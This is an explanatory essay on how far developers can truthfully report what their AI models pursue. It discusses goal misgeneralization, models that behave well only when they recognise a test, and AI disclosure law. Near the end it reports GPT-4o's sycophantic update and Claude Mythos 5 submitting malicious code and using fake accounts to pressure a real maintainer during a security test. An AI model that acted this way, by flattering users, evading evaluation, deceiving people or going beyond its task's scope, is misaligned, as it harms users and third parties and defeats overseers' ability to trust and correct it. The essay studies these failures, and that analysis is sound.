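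The result depends on how often each kind of agent is assumed to act on its goal. If each did so only 55% of the time, the same step would move the probability only to 55%.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran essentially this experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. The researchers trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

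Researchers trained a network to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one. It happened even though the reward had been correct throughout training.

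Moving the coin made "get the coin" an implausible objective, but the agent could have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Training had also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward. Its estimates peaked when the agent was just short of the wall. So the critic and the component that chose the moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

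A success rate alone would have concealed much of this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, since the coin was often in its path, so the agent's score does not show that it was seeking coins with mediocre skill. Its small lead probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Armstrong's company was promoting its own remedy for the problem, but the comparison with the crude program doesn't depend on that remedy.

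### Language models

Language models face far more varied situations than a video game character, and nobody can reduce their possible goals to a short list like "coin", "wall" and "right". The closest analogue to CoinRun so far is a model that researchers built to fail. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions by two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled B. Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

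The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, though the questions differed only in their labels. When trained on B instead, the model answered as Bob and its accuracy on A collapsed. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only on questions labelled A would see the model getting better at answering questions.

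Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a weighted mixture of policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to every possible prompt. Training increases the weight of the policies that earn the most reward and drives the other weights towards zero. In an idealised version of the mixture, if two policies earn equally high rewards, the one that began with more weight grows faster. In the corridor, training would therefore amplify whichever tendency the network had at the start, "get the coin" or "go right", even if the developer wanted the other.

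Barzdukas and colleagues call this an existence proof and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. A less artificial case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a case of models generalizing in unintended ways. Bad advice on one subject fits both a model that is bad at that subject and a model that is harmful in general, so the developer can't tell from the training examples which one they will get.

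*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to label computer code. A human engineer provides the training labels, which are always correct. The agent could learn to give the correct label or to give the label the engineer would give. Either policy would score perfectly in training, and the two differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reconstructed the rewards behind models trained to avoid toxic text. Several reconstructions performed about equally well, yet some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The paper considers this variety a strength because it reflects the variability of human preferences, but it is a drawback for anyone who has to report which reward the model was trained on.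 *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the set of possible rewards by giving failures a special role in the reconstruction instead of treating all comparisons alike.

### Simplicity and the training record

Nobody gives every possible explanation equal weight, and it seems reasonable to favour simple ones. In the corridor, an observer might start out thinking "go right" is nine times as likely as "get the coin" because it is simpler. After seeing one step to the left, the observer would revise the odds to 19 to 9 in favour of the coin, a probability of 68%. Good evidence can therefore overcome a preference for simplicity, but until someone moves the coin, the observer's conclusion rests entirely on that preference.

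Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed description is about as short as the original. The shortest descriptions include absurd ones, such as one in which the agent has no goal and just does what it does. People still judge one another's goals fairly consistently, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions about what sensible behaviour looks like. Those assumptions may not suit a neural network.

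It is also hard to predict what will be simple for a network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape usually mattered more than colour for other maze agents trained to find coloured shapes.

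The training record helps more, because it rules out every goal that would have scored badly, and varied training rules out more goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a maze agent trained to find cheese in a corner kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large area.

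The training record may also help predict which of the remaining goals a system has learned. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find either one object or two different objects in succession, then tested which object they chose in mazes, using 276 pairs of objects. Training had not specified how to choose between objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in the rest 89.7% of the time. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted preferences well from the training history.

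Training on coloured shapes is very different from training a chatbot in many stages, but the finding suggests that learned goals depend on training in ways people can study. The training record is weakest as evidence of a model's goal where the training design gives two goals the same score. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, more of their ratings won't distinguish a model that optimizes for correctness from one that optimizes for convincing them.

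### Choosing new settings and making narrower claims

Moving the coin revealed something about the agent's objective that a million training runs could not. In principle, changing the environment can remove almost all the ambiguity about an objective. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that this would happen if an observer could watch an optimal agent in environments covering every possible set of consequences. The remaining ambiguity would be harmless, such as whether the agent counts its reward in single points or in tens.

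Investigators can run only a limited number of tests, so they need settings where the most likely rival goals require different actions. Sometimes they then need very little information to tell the goals apart. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues promoted a remedy in which a program compares the old levels with unlabelled new ones and constructs two candidate rewards, which turned out to be "get the coin" and "go right". A person then picks between two pictures, each showing success under one candidate. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

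But somebody, or some program, has to think of a rival goal before it can be tested. Langosco and colleagues tested "go to the wall" because they had noticed that the wall was always next to the coin. In a chatbot's training data, helpfulness is correlated with many other properties, including length, confidence, agreement with the user and whatever else raters happen to like.

A developer may not need to identify the objective. Skalse and colleagues use the term *ambiguity tolerance* for cases where ambiguity does no harm because every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Suppose a company claims only that its assistant doesn't drag out conversations to keep people on the site. The company can leave open whether the assistant aims at helpfulness, approval or nothing in particular. To support its claim, it needs test cases where a short answer would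 serve the user and a long one would keep them talking. If the assistant drags out none of 3,000 independent conversations of this kind, the company can be 95% confident that it drags out fewer than about one in a thousand such conversations.

This is probably the most useful of the replies, because it replaces an unanswerable question with a testable one. But the figure applies only to cases like those in the sample. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model that was given six kinds of task, and training it on any three taught it to refuse the other three. An investigator who sampled only from the three trained kinds could run thousands of tests without seeing this pattern.

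### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A test can distinguish between two goals only if the system acts on its goal during the test. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier models can tell artificial evaluations from real use, and recent reports of models reasoning about which behaviour a grader would score best.

The corridor example can show how much this weakens the evidence. Replace the agent that goes right with one that goes right except when it recognises a test, in which case it acts exactly like a coin-seeker. Call this agent a chameleon, and let q be the chance that it recognises the test. When the coin is on the left, the probability that it steps left is:

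$$P(\text{left}\mid\text{chameleon}) = 0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)$$

An observer who starts with even odds between a coin-seeker and a chameleon ends up with these probabilities:

| Chance that the chameleon recognises the test | Probability of coin-seeker after one step left | Probability of coin-seeker after many steps left in the same test | Probability of chameleon after one step right |
|---|---|---|---|
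| 0% | 95% | Nearly 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 66% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 52% | 53% | 74% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Making a test longer hardly helps, because an agent that has recognised the test at the start will behave well to the end. Good moves within one test, however many there are, cannot multiply the odds by more than 1/q. Running more tests helps only if the agent could fail to recognise each one independently of the others. If it recognises a whole style of test, a thousand tests in that style provide little more evidence than one.

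Bad behaviour remains informative at higher rates of test recognition than good behaviour does. Even if the chameleon recognises 90% of tests, a single step to the right raises the probability that the model is the chameleon to 74%, whereas a step to the left raises the probability that it is the coin-seeker to only 52%. Test recognition therefore weakens a developer's claim that its model is safe more than it weakens a critic's evidence that the model is not safe.

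A system can change its behaviour to suit the context without planning to deceive anyone. In the model with Alice and Bob, a label at the start of the question was enough to switch the behaviour. A chatbot could have learned to be careful in conversations that look like exams simply because it was trained on many such conversations.

Dates can work as labels too. Barzdukas and colleagues built a third model whose tasks carried years from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on that year's tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks corrected the underperformance for that year only. A developer who kept retraining and retesting such a model on current tasks would get good results each time, but would be wrong to expect them on the following year's tasks.

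To use the table, an investigator also needs an estimate of q. Some models write that they suspect they are being tested, and investigators can count those remarks. The count gives only a rough lower limit, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Investigators can reduce q by making tests more like real use, or by studying records of real use, where there is no test to recognise. But these records have the same weakness as the training runs in the corridor, because they separate two goals only if users happen to create a situation in which the goals require different actions.

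## What a truthful report would have to contain

A developer's evidence about what its model pursues is usually incomplete, and the model may have recognised that some of the tests behind that evidence were tests. Whether the developer can still report truthfully depends on how much it claims and on what "truthful" means.

### Sincere, accurate and warranted

A report is *sincere* if the developer believes it, *accurate* if it is correct, and *warranted* if the developer's evidence supports it. If a company tells customers that its CoinRun agent goes for the coin, that statement can meet some of these standards and fail others.

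| What happened | Sincere | Accurate | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff watched only levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent does seek coins. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff watched only those levels. The agent just runs to the right. | Yes | No | No |
| Staff moved the coin in many levels and the agent always fetched it. It had recognised the tests, which nobody had reason to suspect. | Yes | No | Yes |
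| Staff ran good tests and the agent does seek coins. The sales manager distrusts the tests but makes the claim anyway. | No | Yes | Yes |

Accuracy alone isn't enough. Staff who watched only the original levels would say the same thing about either kind of agent, so their statement can't help customers tell which kind they are buying.

Sincerity is harder to judge in a company than in a person, because a press officer may believe a claim that the engineers know to be false. Customers would still reasonably call that claim dishonest.

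OpenAI's Model Spec includes the principle "Don't be sycophantic", yet the company had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after noticing that it was sycophantic. The principle may have been a sincere and accurate statement of OpenAI's intent throughout, but it would have been false as a description of the updated model. The written intention was still useful because, as Chan points out, it gave OpenAI a baseline for recognising the problem.

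### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue that no developer can truthfully report its system's learned objective:

1. A developer can truthfully report what its system optimizes only if it knows what the system optimizes.
2. The developer knows only the training signal and a sample of the system's behaviour.
3. The training signal and a sample of behaviour do not settle the learned objective.
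4. Therefore, the developer cannot truthfully report the learned objective.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is only partly true.

A developer can make a truthful report without knowing what its model optimizes. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain, but the forecast is truthful if the evidence supports that figure. Likewise, a developer can say that its model probably pursues a particular objective, and give its confidence and reasons. The evidence has to support the stated confidence, so a developer with weak evidence can still report, but should make a weaker claim.

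Developers can also learn more than the training signal and a sample of behaviour. They can change the training and see what happens, as Marks and colleagues did when they left out the documents about reward-model flaws. Outsiders usually can't do this. Developers can look inside the network too, although the probes in the grid experiment show how hard the results are to interpret. Still, the premise is about right for a company that has run no such experiments, and it may become more accurate. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) relays a report that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about signs that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

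Evidence about a system's objective can be good enough to rely on without being proof, just as doctors reasonably rely on drug trials that don't prove the drug will help the next patient. The sceptic's best reply is that a drug can't detect that it is being tested, while a model may detect this and behave differently. This difference is serious, and good test results for models therefore deserve less trust than good trial results for drugs. It doesn't affect claims about the training code or what the developer intended.

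The argument therefore counts against an unqualified statement such as "our assistant optimizes for users' benefit", if it is meant as a claim about the learned objective, but not against more limited claims.

### From "we trained on this reward" to "it has no other objective"

Developers can make claims of very different strength about the same assistant:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could still be wrong or misleading |
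|---|---|---|
| We trained on this reward | Training code and logs | A bug made the code reward something else |
| We intended it to help users | Design documents and records of decisions | Staff also had an aim they left out |
| It behaved this way in these tests | Complete test results | The company left out bad results, or the model recognised the tests |
| It will behave this way in similar use | A random sample of that use | Users start making different requests |
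| It aims to help users, even in unfamiliar settings | Tests where rival objectives require different actions | An untested rival fits the results |
| It has no other objective | Tests that rule out every other objective | It has an objective that nobody thought of |

A company can fully support the claim about its reward from its own records. No realistic amount of testing would fully support the claim that the model has no other objective. To see why, suppose investigators initially think there is a 60% chance that the assistant aims to help users, a 30% chance that it has one of the rival objectives on their list, and a 10% chance that it has some objective they haven't thought of. They then test for every rival on the list and rule them all out. If the unlisted objectives would have produced the same results as helpfulness, the new probability of helpfulness is:

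$$P(\text{helpfulness} \mid \text{results}) = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.10} \approx 86\%$$

The probability that the system optimizes an unlisted objective has risen from 10% to 14%, because the tests ruled out only listed objectives. Repeating the tests won't lower that probability. The investigators need a test that could detect an unlisted objective, or a better understanding of which objectives training tends to produce.

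Claims about test results are easier to support, but they can mislead by omission. A company that ran forty tests and described only the thirty its model passed would say nothing false. A report of "no bad behaviour in 3,000 conversations" means much less if the model's output in half of them mentioned that the conversation might be a test.

A truthful report about an assistant might read: "We rewarded answers that raters preferred. We wanted the assistant to help users and not to prolong their conversations. In 3,000 test conversations where helping the user and prolonging the conversation required different answers, it never dragged out the conversation. In 4% of them it mentioned that it might be in a test, and it may have noticed more often. We did not test conversations longer than an hour. We do not know whether it has other objectives." Readers could check most of this report, though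 they may find it less reassuring than "our assistant optimizes for your benefit".

### What the European Union asks developers to document

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the technical documentation that companies must keep about general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. One item covers the design of the model and its training process, including training methods, key design choices and the assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A separate item covers the tasks the model is intended to perform.

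The word "designed" makes the question about what the developer intended. The CoinRun researchers could have correctly answered "to collect the coin", whatever their agent had learned.

The official form for this documentation confirms that reading. It puts the question under "Training process", and its sample answer, which the compliance-software company Dastra reproduces, gives the training objective as next-word prediction followed by training on human preferences. A developer could copy this answer almost unchanged for many chatbots, even if they behaved very differently.

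The question can still expose a badly chosen training objective, though not a learned objective that differs from a well-chosen one. If an equivalent rule had applied to the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the developer would have had to write that it was designed to predict medical costs. Anyone comparing this with the software's stated purpose could have asked whether cost was a good proxy.

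Annex XI comes closer to covering learned objectives in its additional requirements for models with *systemic risk*, which are the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations is in this category. Developers of these models must also describe their evaluations, including the results and how they identified the model's limitations, and any measures they took to align the model. They must therefore provide evidence about the model's behaviour, but they don't have to conclude what it optimizes.

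Few people will see the answers. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, companies hand over information meant for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, only when the office requests it. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

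### Intentions and tendencies in the Code of Practice

Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though signing doesn't prove compliance. For models with systemic risk, signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 lists what the report must include about the model's behaviour. Point 4 covers how the company *intends* the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. Point 1 covers the model itself, including its "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways.

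Unlike the Annex XI question, the Code separates what the developer wants from what the model tends to do. But it requires only a "high-level description" of propensities, and under Measure 7.1 companies don't have to compare them with the specification. A company could describe its intentions at length, summarise the model's tendencies in a paragraph, and leave the AI Office to spot any mismatch.

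Other parts of the Code make such a mismatch easier to find. Signatories must supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents a company from showing only its best examples, but five samples would usually miss a rare problem. If 2% of outputs were bad, five samples would miss them all about 90% of the time.

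The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this reasoning would no longer hold. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe this reasoning has been materially undermined, for example because the model's propensities have changed or new findings cast doubt on its tests. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months. These rules come closer than most to requiring a warranted report, because they make the company commit in advance to what would change its mind.

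### How specific a specification must be

The Code doesn't state how much detail a specification needs. Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that this depends on what the document is for. In his view, the AI Office needs the specification to judge whether a company's safety measures suit the risks, so it must include every intended behaviour, and every detail, that could significantly affect those risks. For example, a rule that a model should not help build chemical or biological weapons doesn't settle whether the model may explain in general terms how they work, so the company should say which it intends. By contrast, a vague rule about tone might not matter.

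Companies must also explain how a model should handle conflicts between principles, such as being honest and withholding dangerous information. OpenAI's Model Spec contains more than thirty principles, so hundreds of pairs could conflict. Chan argues that the Code requires companies to address only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. He also thinks a company can't reply that it has no intentions, because the measure's wording assumes that it does.

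Chan suggests looking for omissions by comparing the specification with other things the company has said or done. If the company tests its model for sycophancy, it presumably doesn't want a sycophantic model. If it advertises that the model can work for hours alone, it presumably has views on how much autonomy the model should have. How it filters training data may also show which traits it wants. An earlier version of Claude's constitution had no principles about the model's autonomy, an omission that could matter to anyone worried about losing control of the model. If the AI Office suspects an omission, Chan recommends that it ask whether the omission was deliberate.

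System prompts are easier to check because they are exact texts. The AI Office could compare the prompts a company submits with those that outsiders have extracted from its products, although extracted prompts are not always reliable. According to Chan, in March 2026 xAI published system prompts for several products and Anthropic published them for its apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not provided theirs.

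Chan's reading is not binding, but his checks are practical, and regulators could carry out most of them without access to the model. The checks test whether a company has fully and honestly stated its intentions. A specification could pass all of them even if the model optimized for something its developer had never considered.

### Enforcement in Europe

The obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, the first year was a period of cooperation with signatories, and full enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

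The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews's reporting.

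By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The companies might argue that the Act doesn't apply, since it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as an open question. Officials have said publicly that they asked about security, outside evaluation, monitoring and the incidents, but have not mentioned asking what the models were designed to optimise for.

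Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to a formal request. A company that honestly believed a false answer could still be fined if it was negligent in not checking it, though it would have a better defence if it had taken proper care. But since the Annex XI question concerns design, a company could answer it correctly without investigating the learned objective.

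### False statements in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) deals more directly with what companies say. It bars any developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from such models or how the developer manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

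The ban exempts a false statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". In the terms used above, the statement has to be both sincere and, roughly, warranted. A company that sincerely called its model safe without having tested it would meet only the first requirement.

The ban is also narrow. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The ban could cover the claim "Our model does not try to escape oversight", but it almost certainly would not cover "Our assistant optimizes for your benefit, not for our revenue", though other consumer-protection laws might. The reports that SB 53 makes developers publish must include a model's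 intended uses, but they don't have to include what it was trained to optimize or what it appears to pursue.

Another part of the law covers behaviour that could point to an unwanted objective. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to the state within fifteen days of discovering it. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to produce it, and it doesn't require the developer to explain why the model deceived them.

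The original text of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. This was mainly a test of sincerity, and a company that had never investigated its model could easily have passed it. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 instead bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the signed version closely follows California's law but differs in a few important ways, so California's good-faith exemption doesn't by itself establish that New York offers one. The law takes effect on 1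 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Whether liability makes reports accurate or vague

A company that faces a penalty for false statements can check its claims more carefully or make fewer of them. Commenters on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about which to expect. One argued that companies already had reasons to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, and another replied that a penalty could always add to those reasons. One commenter thought the penalty would help on balance, provided the law also required companies to make sufficiently detailed statements.

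A calculation with invented figures shows what the result depends on. Suppose a specific claim about a model would earn a company $200,000 in sales. It has a 10% chance of being false, and regulators would detect half of all false claims. For $100,000, the company can investigate and correct any errors it finds, which reduces the chance of a false claim to 1%. Subtracting the costs from the sales gives the company's expected gain:

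| Choice | If the penalty is $1 million | If the penalty is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Make the claim unchecked | $150,000 | −$300,000 |
| Check it, then make it | $95,000 | $50,000 |
| Say nothing specific | $0 | $0 |

The company does best to make the claim unchecked if the penalty is the smaller one, and to check first if it is the larger. But if checking cost $300,000, the company would do best to say nothing specific under the larger penalty. Liability should therefore improve claims that are cheap to check, such as which reward a company used in training. It is more likely to produce vague statements about learned objectives, because these are expensive to investigate and hard to confirm.

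California's exemption encourages developers to check, because a company that investigated properly and spoke in good faith would owe nothing even if it turned out to be wrong. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the amendments that added this exemption also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which weakens that incentive. The exemption's effect will also depend heavily on what courts consider reasonable. If hardly any company looks for unintended objectives, a developer that didn't look may be able to argue that it followed normal practice.

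A rule that requires specific disclosures makes it harder for a company to withhold information. If the company has to supply all its relevant evaluation results, random samples of outputs and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail, it can't comply by writing "we are committed to safety". It can still word its conclusions cautiously, but readers will have some evidence to judge for themselves.

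Someone must also be able to tell when a detailed statement is false. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties under European law rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about things like evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Those claims are among the easier ones to verify, because a regulator can inspect records or rerun a test. To verify a claim about a learned objective, the regulator would need investigators who could find an objective the company had missed or concealed.

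## Deployed models that behaved against their stated aims

Developers sometimes learn after releasing a model that it does not behave as they said it would. Two such failures are unusually well documented, one in ChatGPT and one in a British government test. It is harder to tell what either failure shows about the objective the model had learned.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that broke its Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. The update was meant to make the model's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

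The first explanation was that the developer had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison criticised this as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller explanation that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Other changes included fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

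An invented example shows how a new signal can change what training favours while the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is:

$$\text{reward} = (1-w)\times\text{primary score} + w\times\text{user rating}$$

The frank answer still wins by 7.1 to 6.9 at a weight of 30%, but loses by 6.8 to 7.2 at 40%. The ranking changes at one third, and a team that tried only smaller weights couldn't tell that from the winning answer alone.

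Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

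OpenAI released the update because its numbers were favourable and users had responded well, even though a few people were uneasy. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

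The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, which will then do well in a trial that measures whether people like it. The testers who felt uneasy were the only check described in either account that did not depend on a score.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, this was largely an outer alignment failure, like the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need. But OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without the users' ratings to see whether the flattery stopped.

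The episode is weaker evidence about what GPT-4o had come to pursue. The model may have been seeking approval, or it may have picked up a habit of agreeable phrasing with no aim behind it. To find out which, investigators could use the method of Marks and colleagues and mention, in a document the user hasn't asked about, that raters have begun to reward harsh criticism. A model that seeks approval should then become harsher, while one that flatters out of habit should keep flattering. OpenAI could withdraw the update without knowing which explanation was right, but it would need to know before saying what the model optimized for.

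### Claude Mythos 5 in a British security test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

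This conduct went against the developer's aims. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI accepts some responsibility for the set-up. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and not told the models to stay off the internet. Those choices explain how the model could reach outsiders, but not why it deceived one of them.

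The nine runs also differed greatly in seriousness. UK AISI counted 17 out-of-scope actions by Mythos 5 and said most of the incident's cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

#### Whether the model was simply mistaken

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona", meaning a character planted by the designers of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, for AISI.

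On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the code was submitted and added as many as 16 clarifications, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program made up the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions.

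With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in all 25 runs with the full set of 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model's answers changed with the evidence but its conduct did not, so a mistake about who the maintainer was can't explain this pattern. Explicitly prohibiting the behavior made far more difference than presenting the facts that would justify a prohibition. A developer who had only interviewed Mythos 5 about such situations would have been reassured.

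Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. They were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear contradictions between words and conduct in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

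Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which is circular. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task.

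#### Two explanations

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish the task. A model may earn more reward by deciding that an obstacle is unreal and continuing than by weighing the evidence properly, which may lead it to stop and earn nothing. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

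Anthropic does have that information. In September it assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems after a testing error left them connected to the internet. It found biased reasoning there too, along with recklessness, by which it means a readiness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It could not identify a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which Anthropic says suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it.

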